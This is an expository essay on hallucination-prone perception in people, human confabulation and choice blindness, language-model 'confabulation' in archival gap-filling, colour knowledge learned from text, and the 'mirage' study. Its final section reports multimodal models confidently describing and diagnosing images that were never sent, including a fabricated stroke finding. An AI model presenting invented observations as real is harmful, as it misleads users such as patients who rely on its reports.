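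Three other experiments in the same paper used speech instead of photographs and did not show a similar effect. Across the three, 219 people judged whether distorted clips contained speech, listened to the clear originals, and then judged the clips again. They improved a good deal, but hallucination-prone people did not improve more than anyone else. The correlation between proneness to hallucination and improvement was 0.02 in the first experiment. In the second it was 0.22, but fell to 0.07 after the analysis adjusted for how well people did at the start. The third experiment used harder clips and presented the originals in small batches, to match the picture procedure more closely, and the correlation was −0.02.

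In the second experiment, hallucination-prone people were worse at picking out speech before they heard the originals. They had been told to listen for it, unlike the people who noticed it spontaneously in the scanner. Noticing unexpected speech quickly is evidently a different skill from judging whether each clip contains speech.

### Tones that nobody played

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, trained 59 people to expect a tone when they saw a checkerboard, then increasingly left the tone out. The participants formed four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but heard no voices, 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither voices nor a diagnosed illness. In each of 360 trials, participants saw the checkerboard and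 listened for a faint tone in white noise. The tone was usually present in the early trials and became less frequent as the experiment went on.

All four groups sometimes reported tones on silent trials. People who heard voices in daily life reported them more often, whether or not they were ill, and with more confidence. Brain areas that respond to real tones were more active when participants reported a tone in silence than when they correctly reported none, so they had probably heard something rather than guessed.

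Powers and colleagues fitted a model to the answers, with a number ν for the weight of expectation relative to the senses. A simplified version shows what this number does:

estimate = (signal + ν × expectation) ÷ (1 + ν)

Suppose the pairings have led a listener to expect a tone with a probability of 0.8. Let the signal be 0 for silence, 0.25 for a very faint tone and 0.75 for a fairly clear one. The estimated probability that a tone was present is then:

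| What the ear receives | Equal weight (ν = 1) | Strong expectation (ν = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Very faint tone | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Fairly clear tone | 0.78 | 0.79 |

If both listeners report a tone whenever the estimate is above one half, only the one whose ν is 3 will hear one in silence. The two hardly differ when the tone is clear. Similarly, in the experiment, people who heard voices differed from the rest only when there was no tone or one so faint that people would normally detect it a quarter of the time. The researchers estimated that ν was higher in those who heard voices. Since this estimate of ν comes mainly from the same answers it is meant to explain, it describes the difference between the groups better than it proves the cause.

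The table also shows that the stronger expectation makes silence and a fairly clear tone harder to tell apart. They are 0.38 apart with equal weights, but only 0.19 apart with the stronger expectation. Powers and colleagues likewise found that people who heard voices were less sensitive to the difference between tone and no tone. They correctly reported more of the very faint tones, but they also reported more tones when there were none.

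A strong expectation can help with pictures and hurt with tones. This may be because people expect a tone with the checkerboard on every trial, so the expectation cannot help them tell which trials have one, whereas a remembered photograph fits only the blotches made from it. Someone who relies heavily on the photograph can therefore become better at telling the pictures apart, not just readier to say that they see a person.

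### One's own guess and someone else's hint

The source of an expectation may also matter. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) played badly distorted words to 98 people. On some trials, people typed their own guess at the word. On others, they saw a word on the screen, which the researchers described as the guess of a speech-recognition program that was not always right. They then heard a word five times, more clearly each time, and typed what they heard.

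The researchers wanted both kinds of guess to be right half the time, but people's own first guesses were right only about 6% of the time. So on half of these trials, the computer instead played a distorted spoken version of whatever word the person had typed.

Hallucination-prone people held on longer to their own wrong guesses, and were less accurate than others when the word on the screen was correct. They had no significant advantage even when their own guess was right. The effects were small. When the word on the screen was correct, a questionnaire score 60 points higher, about one standard deviation, went with accuracy about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

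Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest that hallucination-prone people make good use of outside information when it is clearly reliable, as the photographs were, but otherwise prefer their own guesses. That would reconcile their result with the one from the two-tone pictures. It does not explain why clear recordings of the original sentences, which were just as reliable as photographs, gave hallucination-prone people no extra help in the three experiments with speech. Such information may help them more with pictures than with speech, or the early result with pictures may have been partly due to chance.

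### Do people with psychosis have strong priors?

The experiment with tones has held up fairly well. The review *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that people at high risk of psychosis also hear more tones that nobody played. Larger samples show effects in the same direction, but the effects are small. In *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, Pokorny, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested over 800 adolescents and young adults, many of them at risk. Those who reported more faces in upside-down two-tone pictures and more speech in distorted clips tended to have more severe symptoms. The correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in severity.

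Every picture in that study contained a face and every clip contained speech, so "yes" was always the right answer. A high score could mean that someone perceived more or just said yes more often. Pokorny and colleagues therefore also asked for the sex and age of each face, and the link with symptoms remained after they allowed for how often people got these right. This makes a tendency to say yes a less likely explanation, though they accept that they cannot rule it out.

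People with long-standing schizophrenia, by contrast, report fewer faces in such pictures. *Increased face detection responses on the mooney faces test* notes that unmedicated people in a first episode of psychosis see faint contrasts better than healthy people do, while people with chronic schizophrenia see them worse. An early advantage may therefore disappear later in the illness, and some of it may come from sharper senses rather than stronger expectations.

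Direct comparisons of patients with healthy people have also produced mixed results. According to *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, some have found too much reliance on priors in schizophrenia and others too little. People with psychosis are less susceptible to some visual illusions, which *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* cites as a sign of weak perceptual priors. The same paper found that psychosis-prone people held more firmly to their existing beliefs. Many theorists therefore think that a person can have weak expectations about simple features, such as brightness or size, and strong ones about words and meanings. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because some combination of strong and weak priors at different levels could fit almost any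 result. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* instead found more imprecision in both the expectations and the sensory evidence.

Another difficulty is explaining how an unusual expectation persists. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* simulated observers who were only slow to update their beliefs, one way to model a strong prior, and they did not meet the paper's criteria for explaining hallucinations. Observers who started with a bias towards hearing things but learned normally also fit poorly, because their bias wore off during the task, whereas patients' bias does not.

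The strong-prior account is better supported as an explanation of hallucinations than of psychosis in general. In the experiment with tones, a larger ν, meaning a heavier reliance on priors, was associated with hearing voices but not with having a diagnosis. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing.

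### When readiness to hear speech pays

Whether hearing speech readily helps depends on how often speech is present. Suppose one listener catches 90% of hidden sentences but also hears speech in 40% of the clips that have none. A more cautious listener catches 70% and hears speech in only 10% of the clips without it. If nine clips in ten contain speech, the first listener is right 87% of the time and the cautious one 72%. If only one in ten does, the figures are 63% and 88%. They do equally well when 60% of the clips contain speech. The cautious listener would therefore do better alone in a quiet house, where hardly any sounds are speech.

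The advantages in these experiments came from detecting a person who was really in the two-tone picture and a sentence that was really in the whistles, not from hallucinating. Only one of the 12 voice-hearers reported hallucinating in the scanner. That hallucination was visual and came during the second run, after the group had noticed the hidden speech sooner than the other participants.

*Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* points out that hallucinations can be very distressing for people with a psychiatric illness and are hard to treat. But many voice-hearers without an illness value their voices, and some try to cultivate them. The voices may benefit these people, but that is not evidence that what the voices say is true.

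A listener who picks a word out of the whistles can check it against the original recording, but someone who hears a voice in silence has no recording to check. Their confidence is a poor substitute, since the people who heard voices were also the most confident that they had heard tones when none had been played.

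## Confabulation by people and by language models

People seldom remember their past fully or know exactly how they made a choice, and they sometimes confabulate, filling the gaps with invented accounts. Some philosophers think these accounts can do good that the truth could not have done at the time. Some researchers take a similar view of the invented accounts that language models produce.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, describe a man known as HW, who had widespread damage to the front of his brain. He correctly said that he was married and had four children, but he said he had been married for four months, when it had been 30 years. When the interviewer asked how he could have four children after four months, he answered that they were adopted, which was also false. An invention that protects an earlier one is called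 a secondary confabulation. HW could not recall the facts, and he gave an answer that seemed plausible to him. Confabulation has no single cause, as Bortolotti and Cox point out in *'Faultless' ignorance* (2009), so philosophers often define it by its lack of grounding in evidence, which means that a confabulated answer can happen to be true.

### The photograph they had turned down

Healthy people also confabulate. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the person the photograph and asked them to explain their choice.

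In three of those six cases, the experimenter used a card trick. A copy of the rejected photograph lay hidden behind the chosen one. He turned both photographs face down and slid the hidden copy across the table while his sleeve covered the chosen one. The switch took about two seconds, and the person then picked up the face they had just rejected.

The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed something look through the photographs and pick out the swaps. Including these, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. How similar the two faces were made no difference. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at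 the time. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

The explanations people gave after a swap were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for their real choices, and people were no more likely to say they had no reason. Some people mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so their explanations must be confabulations. Other explanations must have been left over from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. An explanation such as "she has a nice face" could fit either photograph.

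Johansson and colleagues' result shows that nobody, including the speaker, can tell an invented reason from a real one by how confident or detailed it is. They also consider a radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and truthful explanation is what needs proof. The result does not establish this, because the reasons people give can still be real even if invented ones look the same.

The effect extends beyond faces. For *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall et al. asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other bitter grapefruit. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* cites similar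 results for moral decisions and for people's reports of their own symptoms.

Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness", which may be too strong a term. They had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents changes in pupils and behaviour as evidence that people covertly detect some swaps. If so, some people who seemed to notice nothing may have had an inkling that something was wrong and gone along with it anyway.

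### Invented reasons and later preferences

An invented reason can persist after the conversation ends. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarizes earlier work showing that people even come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds of the switch.

Political opinions can shift for longer. In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their views on prominent political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. They concluded that false beliefs about one's earlier answers, combined with confabulated reasoning, can cause lasting changes in attitudes. In a related experiment, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the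 attitude changes were still present in a second session about a week later, and they were largest among people who had been free to confabulate at length.

So explaining an answer seems to have an effect beyond that of seeing it, though it is less clear why. *The right face at the wrong place* lists several possible reasons why preferences change after false feedback. People may adjust their preferences to fit the choice they think they made, remember an option better because they believe they chose it, or want to be consistent.

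Suppose a woman opposes a tax on petrol, is then shown her answer altered to support it, and explains that the tax would reduce traffic. A week later she supports the tax. Her explanation helped change her mind, so it is now true of her present opinion, but it is still false of the opinion she first gave. Her later support is no evidence that she supported the tax all along, because giving the explanation might well have led her to support it even if she had opposed it before.

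### Epistemic innocence

Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, argues that confabulation can benefit people's knowledge as well as their mood. She and Ema Sullivan-Bissett call a belief epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions, which Imperfect Cognitions' *Implicit bias and epistemic innocence* (2014) states as follows:

1. The belief gives the person some significant epistemic benefit at a certain time. For example, it helps them to gain, keep or make good use of important true beliefs.
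2. No alternative belief that would bring the same benefit is available to the person at that time.

The name comes from criminal law. Self-defence can justify an act that would otherwise be an offence, because the act prevents a serious harm. Duress can excuse someone who had no real alternative. Similarly, a false belief might prevent a serious loss of knowledge, or might be the best that a person with a damaged memory can manage. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett do not claim that such a belief is justified, or that its benefits outweigh its costs.

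The argument that confabulation can be useful is most convincing for dementia. In one example, a woman vividly remembers walking on the beach with her parents that morning, but the walk took place 60 years ago. Her memory has the wrong date and implies that her parents are alive, but it preserves the truth that she grew up near the sea and loved those walks. It also gives her something to talk about when she might otherwise withdraw from company. An accurate memory would do all this with fewer errors, but her illness prevents her from recalling one.

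Her benefit depends on the part of the memory that is true. She cannot tell which part that is, although a relative who knows the family's history can.

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) extends the argument to healthy people. Her main example is a 1977 study in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose the rightmost pair, but they explained their choice by its softness or colour. Other psychologists have since disputed that position was the cause. Bortolotti thinks that such an explanation helps people see themselves as competent and consistent, and that people who see themselves this way persist longer with their goals, including the goal of finding things out. An explanation based on position would be more accurate but would do less for the speaker's confidence. Explaining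 the choice by softness or colour also gives other people a reason they can discuss and perhaps correct.

The truth may be unavailable for different reasons. People cannot observe by introspection how position affects their choice. A manager who has learned about unconscious bias may be unwilling to believe she has any. Someone who hears the correct explanation may dismiss it as absurd.

Bortolotti's evidence for the benefit is indirect. She cites a study in which job-hunting graduates were more likely to get desirable offers if they played down how much their preferences fluctuated, and research linking a sense of control to persistence. These findings concern confidence and consistency in general, and don't include the comparison needed to support the argument, between people who confabulated and people who admitted they didn't know.

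### Could the choosers have known better?

Bortolotti leaves choice blindness aside in her paper, but it is a useful test of her conditions because the experimenters know which photograph each person chose. For example, a participant holding the photograph she rejected might say she chose it for the woman's earrings.

Her explanation seems to bring her little epistemic benefit. She keeps her sense that she chooses for reasons, and perhaps some confidence. But the experimenter does not question her explanation, so it goes uncorrected, and she now has a false belief about her own taste. If she learns anything from the experiment, it is when the researchers later tell her about the trick.

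It is also doubtful that her case meets the condition about alternatives. She could have given the true account, "this isn't the one I chose", as some people did. She had seen the right photograph only seconds earlier, and would probably have noticed the swap if she had been looking for one. The truth was easier for her to find than for the woman who remembers the beach. But she had no reason to suspect a card trick, and people can't constantly check for them.

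According to Bortolotti, people who confabulate do not realise they are ignorant, so they see no reason to say "I don't know". She adds that this answer could end the conversation if the listener took it to mean that the choice had no reason. But she accepts that it would encourage discussion even better than a confabulation if the listener took it to mean that there was a reason still to find. This concession weakens her case considerably, because an honest answer may also encourage conversation, and only the feeling of competence requires confabulation.

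Another objection is that a plausible explanation makes it harder for people to overcome their ignorance of themselves. Bortolotti herself gives an example in The Brains Blog's *Confabulation*. She imagines recommending Tim over Arya for a job and explaining that he is more confident and experienced. In fact, the two are equal on both counts, and her real reason is an unconscious bias, which the respectable explanation hides. Bortolotti points out that the rest of the panel can challenge her evidence, and here they could do so just by reading the two CVs.

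People are much less likely to challenge other explanations. The philosopher Elly Vintiadis describes a victim of domestic violence who excuses her partner by saying he had too much to drink. Where such violence is common, the people around her may accept the excuse, and it will then keep her from understanding that he is abusing her. Bortolotti answers that confabulations are only potentially innocent, and that whether one is innocent depends on the situation.

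This answer makes her view more defensible but also less reassuring. If the epistemic benefit comes from other people's corrections, a confabulation is most innocent when someone nearby knows better and is willing to say so. In the political experiments, where nobody corrected them, people who explained an opinion that was not theirs moved further towards it.

### Are hallucinations better stories?

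In *Confabulation* (2024), Sui, Duede and colleagues defended the hallucinations of language models, which most researchers at the time treated purely as a fault. They argued that invented answers resemble stories more than true answers do, and that people use stories to communicate and make sense of things.

To test the first part of this argument, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as containing a story or not. They defined a text's narrativity as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the classifier assigned to the text being a story. They then scored three existing collections of replies from conversations. The table gives the average scores, excluding replies that were only partly hallucinated. Its last column is estimated from the averages and spread of the scores, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed.

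| Collection | Hallucinated replies | True replies | Chance that a random hallucinated reply outscores a random true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | about 65% |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | about 64% |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | about 53% |

The differences are moderate in the first two collections and tiny in HaluEval, where the cutoff score for the most story-like quarter of replies was slightly higher among true replies (0.768) than among hallucinated ones (0.759).

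People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, and annotators marked some of them as hallucinations. BEGIN mixes human replies with the output of early models such as GPT-2. HaluEval is the only one of the three in which all the hallucinations came from a chatbot, ChatGPT, and researchers had asked it for plausible but false answers. The larger differences are therefore not mainly evidence about language models, let alone about the errors that today's models make unprompted. The "true" replies in FaithDial also include generic and uncooperative ones, which are unlikely to tell much of a story.

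Sui and colleagues also state in their summary that hallucinated text is more coherent than true text. But the analysis they report on this point relates a reply's coherence to its narrativity, not to whether the reply was hallucinated. They scored coherence with a model trained to recognise conversations that other researchers had deliberately garbled. More story-like replies were more coherent on average, but the link was extremely weak, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004 (0 would mean that narrativity does not help to predict coherence at all). According to their fitted equation, a rise in narrativity from 0 to 1 would increase expected coherence only from about 0.61 to 0.69. The gap in narrativity between hallucinated and true replies in FaithDial corresponds to a difference in coherence of less than 0.01.

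Sui and colleagues cite research on people to argue that story-like text is valuable. Stories tend to persuade better than structured arguments, and telling their own story can help patients recover a sense of who they are after a traumatic event. The researchers still planned to test whether readers gain more from a story-like falsehood than from a dry fact.

Persuasiveness can do harm as well as good, since a moving story can win people over to a treatment that doesn't work. True stories can also persuade and console, so these are benefits of storytelling rather than of hallucination, and in Bortolotti's terms an alternative is usually available.

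### Filling gaps in the archive

The records of the Atlantic slave trade contain very little about the lives of most enslaved people. Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American history and culture, responded with a method she calls critical fabulation. She uses speculative storytelling to describe what might have happened to people the archive leaves out, but she stays close to the surviving evidence and never presents the speculation as fact.

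This takes much careful reading, and archives are vast. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether language models could propose missing events. They began with a digital collection of 20,686 documents by Black writers and thinkers from the early 1700s onwards, some of which had never circulated widely. They wanted the models to infer events rather than remember them, so they searched the public training data of one family of models, OLMo 2, for every sentence in the collection. They discarded about a fifth of the documents because too many of their sentences appeared there. From the rest, they chose 156 people whose names were also rare or absent in the training data.

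OpenAI's o3 model then turned the documents about each person into a timeline, with one sentence per event. Experts in African American studies checked 30 of these timelines and judged 98.3% of the events correct, but only two thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

The researchers hid one event at a time and asked a model to supply it in a single sentence, given the date and the person's other events. A second program compared the model's sentence with the hidden one and counted the answer as correct if the two were similar enough. The researchers set the similarity threshold to match the judgments of a history student, who had decided whether pairs of sentences had the same gist.

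GPT-5-chat did best. It was right about 51.0% of the events with plain instructions, 55.5% with an added hint about the type of event, and 59.7% with the hint and an instruction to act as a historian and storyteller. Most of the other models stayed below 50%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Encouraging models to invent had uneven effects. One prompt told the model to act as an important historian who should "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". With the hint about event type, this prompt raised a small OLMo model's score from 38.5% to 58.8% but lowered a larger OLMo model's score from 48.4% to 34.3%. The most reliable prompt told models to use a document they had not received. Sui and colleagues chose it because such prompts encourage hallucination, but it also gave the document's title, collection and year of publication, which could have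 helped on their own.

Another prompt asked for an answer that was plausible but *incorrect*. It produced the lowest scores for most models, yet GPT-5-chat still matched the hidden event 41.7% of the time when given the hint. The model did not know the right answer, so it may sometimes have given it by accident while trying to avoid it. The scoring may also be lenient toward any sentence about the right kind of event. In either case, the 59.7% score is less impressive than it first seems.

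Models were best at events in which someone held a job or position (44.8% correct on average) and worst at changes in what a person thought or believed (24.9%). This is a drawback for Hartman's purpose, because beliefs portray a forgotten person more vividly than a job title does.

The models also tended to fail on the same events. Of these events, 38.5% were missed by at least 15 of the 19 models, and only 2.2% were missed by none. Checking one model's answer against another's therefore protects a historian less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

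### The limits on invention

Sui and colleagues give the model the position and date of a gap in the record and ask it to fill the gap with a single sentence that stays within what the surrounding events suggest. They want models to offer scholars several possibilities rather than one supposed truth.

Most of these limits depend on how people use the output. In the basic prompt, the researchers ask a model for the "exact missing event summary", and it returns a flat statement that looks just like the documented events around it. Anyone who pasted that statement into the timeline without a label would be presenting speculation as fact. The researchers agree that safeguards and a way to trace each statement's source are needed, but leave both for future work.

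Real gaps in an archive also differ from the gaps in the test. The researchers could score the answers because each hidden event had survived in a document. Events that nobody recorded, or whose records someone destroyed, may be of a different kind. Hartman complains that archives kept some people's stories and lost others. A model that can restore a recorded appointment 60% of the time may do much worse with an unrecorded escape or secret marriage, and no one could measure the difference.

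The test is also in some tension with Hartman's aim of using stories to challenge the official account. It rewards a model for matching the record, so a proposal that departed from the record in an illuminating way would count as wrong.

### Why a coherent story can hide its errors

A coherent story can give a patient with dementia confidence and company, and help her keep some true beliefs about herself. There is no evidence that a language model gains anything similar from its answers, so any benefit must be to the reader. Readers are also less able to correct mistakes than the patient's family, because people generally ask a model about things they don't know, while the family know when she walked on the beach.

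Coherence is normally some evidence of truth, because false accounts tend to clash with other facts. Suppose that half of the accounts someone hears are false. Of the false ones, 60% contradict something the listener already knows, while only 5% of the true ones do, through minor slips. An account that contradicts nothing is then true with a probability of

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%

Now suppose that the tellers patch their stories, as HW did when he said his children were adopted, until only 10% of the false ones contain a contradiction that the listener can spot. The probability falls to

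0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The stories now sound more coherent, but that coherence is almost worthless as evidence that they are true. HW's first answer was easier to recognize as false because it implausibly implied that a couple had four children in four months. His second answer removed the contradiction by adding another falsehood.

Language models raise the same problem, because a false continuation can fit the preceding text just as well as a true one. In the archive test, the model receives the timeline and must write something that fits it. A historian should therefore expect a proposed event to fit whether or not it happened, so the fit is only weak evidence for the event.

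A historian can still use a model's proposal. If the model suggests that a woman spoke at a church meeting in the spring of 1871, the historian can look for the meeting in local newspapers and church records. If she finds a notice that names the woman, that notice is her reason to believe that the woman spoke there. If the model suggests instead that the woman had begun to doubt her faith that spring, there may be no record to check.

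## Language models on colours and pictures they have not seen

A language model can propose an event for a gap in an archive because the surrounding documents make some events more likely than others. It can similarly describe things it has never seen, based on what people usually write about them. Researchers have tested this with colours, which some models have learned about only from text, and by asking models about images without supplying them.

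### Learning colour from words

Text carries information about colour because people tend to mention similar colours in similar contexts. Suppose that, in a small collection of writing, three colour words appear in sentences with "flame", "sunset" and "sea" this many times (the numbers are invented):

| | flame | sunset | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| orange | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| blue | 5 | 5 | 60 |

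To compare two words, one multiplies their matching counts, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each row. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

red and orange: (50 × 40 + 30 × 40 + 2 × 0) ÷ (58.3 × 56.6) = 0.97

red and blue: (50 × 5 + 30 × 5 + 2 × 60) ÷ (58.3 × 60.4) = 0.15

A program that did this would put red close to orange and far from blue without detecting light. Training language models to predict words rewards them for learning the same regularities, though they don't store such a table.

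In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), an early study of the question, Abdou and colleagues used colour as their test case. They warned that language and perception were unlikely to match completely, because people use colour words for more than naming what they see.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate how similar the two colours in each pair were. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4 and above 0.6 for the two older models. When the researchers plotted the colours so that those GPT-4 had rated as similar lay close together, the colours formed the colour wheel.

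However, the models received each colour as a hex code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), orange is (255, 165, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). The straight-line distance from red is 165 units to orange and 361 to blue, so arithmetic alone could produce much of the correlation with people's judgements. Marjieh and colleagues therefore replaced the codes with ordinary colour names, and GPT-4's correlation with people was still 0.79. The correlation was 0.53 when GPT-4 received only words that people associated with each colour. With pictures of the colours it was 0.77, no better than with the names.

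GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its results cannot by themselves show what a model can learn from text alone. But it improved on the older models about as much for musical pitch as for colour, which suggests that the images were not the main reason for the improvement. The older models were trained without images, so their results are clearer evidence.

The models also picked up differences between languages. Russian has separate common words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used both when it named colours in Russian. It was less like people in other ways. When given 330 colours and 15 English names to choose from, its most common choice was "turquoise" for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people.

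### What colour is mathematics?

For *Statistical or embodied?* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues asked people and GPT-3.5 questions with no correct answer. According to Savchuk's *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (2025), they recruited over 500 men with normal colour vision and over 150 colour-blind men. The men chose which of a dozen colours best and least matched various terms, including emotions, academic subjects, numbers and made-up words. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question more than 100 times.

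For a given term, around 20% to 40% of the men in each group agreed on a colour, compared with the 8% expected by chance. The most common colour for "math" was blue, and GPT-3.5 chose blue even more consistently. For the made-up word "gricker", people most often chose grey, but the model overwhelmingly chose green. Both colours start with "gr", as the word does, so spelling might have suggested either. For the opposite of "math", people most often chose pink and the model most often chose purple.

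If one model answers a question 100 times and its answers agree, that shows the model is consistent. It doesn't show that many separate learners have arrived at the same association, as agreement among 100 people would.

The study also tested colour metaphors, adding professional painters as a group. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, reports that ChatGPT could explain "a very pink party" by the link between pink and happiness, but failed more often on phrases such as "the meeting made him burgundy". Painters interpreted unfamiliar colour metaphors better than the other groups did.

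Colour-blind and colour-seeing people gave similar answers, and both differed from the model. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, the researchers suggest, based on this similarity, that seeing colour isn't strictly necessary for understanding colour language. In an article, Savchuk draws nearly the opposite lesson, that even limited experience of colour is key. The comparison cannot show which is right, because most colour-blind people see some colours. Studying people born with no colour vision would be a better test.

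Guilbeault argues in AIhub's interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that if colour-blind people relied only on patterns in language, their answers should have been closer to the model's. This is some evidence that people use more than text. But colour-blind people also have emotions, hear sounds and talk with people who see colour, so the model may have lacked something other than colour vision. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and its failures don't show the limit of what a model can learn from text.

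### The usual colour and the colour of this apple

Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, had GPT-4 rate how strongly various concepts went with 71 colours, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. An earlier version, Mukherjee's *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024), suggests using such ratings to design charts whose colours readers find intuitive. For this purpose the ratings only have to match people's associations, which a designer can check by asking some readers.

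Suppose a blind man asks a text-only model what colour the apple in his hand is, and 70% of the apples in local shops are red. If he tells the model nothing else, its best answer is "red", which will be right 70% of the time. But it would give the same answer if he were holding a green apple, so he learns from it only what colour apples usually are.

If he has a colour sensor that reads out a hex code, the model can name the colour. Its knowledge of colour is then useful, but the evidence about the apple comes from the sensor.

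### Diagnoses from scans that nobody sent

A model that accepts images can use visual evidence about an object, but many such models answer as if they had received an image even when none arrived. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this the mirage effect. The model describes the image it never received without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is missing. They distinguish this from hallucination, which they define as inventing details within a valid context. If hallucination is defined more widely as output with no support in the model's input, the mirage effect is a particularly clear case. Human vision fills the blind spot from the surrounding scene, but the model has only the question to work from.

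The researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, birds and number plates, and sent them without the images to models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. GPT-5, one of the models tested, also scored the answers. It counted an answer towards the rate if the answer neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

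The invented details were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave BYR 3342 as the number on a Texas plate and 98 as the number of people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Anyone who saw both answers would know that something was wrong, but either could seem convincing alone.

Some of the medical answers could have done serious harm. Gemini-3-Pro reported an acute stroke on the left side of the brain from an MRI scan that did not exist. GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality in a missing chest X-ray, and such false reassurance could be just as dangerous.

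Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a description and final diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image, with a prompt that falsely stated that one image was attached. The model gave diagnoses of disease more often than normal findings or refusals, and its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Because of the false statement, these results don't show how often the error would occur in ordinary use. Models in the companies' own apps detected missing images more often, but a similar statement about attachments largely removed that advantage.

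Ordinary software can check whether a file has arrived before passing a question to the model. This check would prevent the simplest version of the error, but it cannot show whether a model uses an image that does arrive.

### Good marks without the pictures

Researchers usually measure a model's vision with benchmarks, standard sets of questions about images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models' accuracy without the images was 70–80% of their accuracy with them.

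Part of the score that models keep without images comes from luck. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two thirds of that score by guessing at random. The table covers MicroVQA, which has 1,042 questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions. Both offer options A to E, so random guessing should score about 20%. To correct for this, the last column subtracts 20 percentage points from the scores with and without images before dividing.

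| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, MicroVQA | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

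The scores without images come from counts that Asadi and colleagues give for a later step of their study. They state that every model scored more points without images than it gained when images were added, but by these counts that is not true of Gemini-3-Pro on either benchmark. It seems to have gained considerably more from the images than the other two models did.

All three models still did much better than chance without seeing any pictures. A model can guess some answers without the picture because a question about where a fracture is implies that there is one, some wrong options are implausible, and some diseases are much more common than others. The questions may also have been in the models' training data, since the benchmarks are public.

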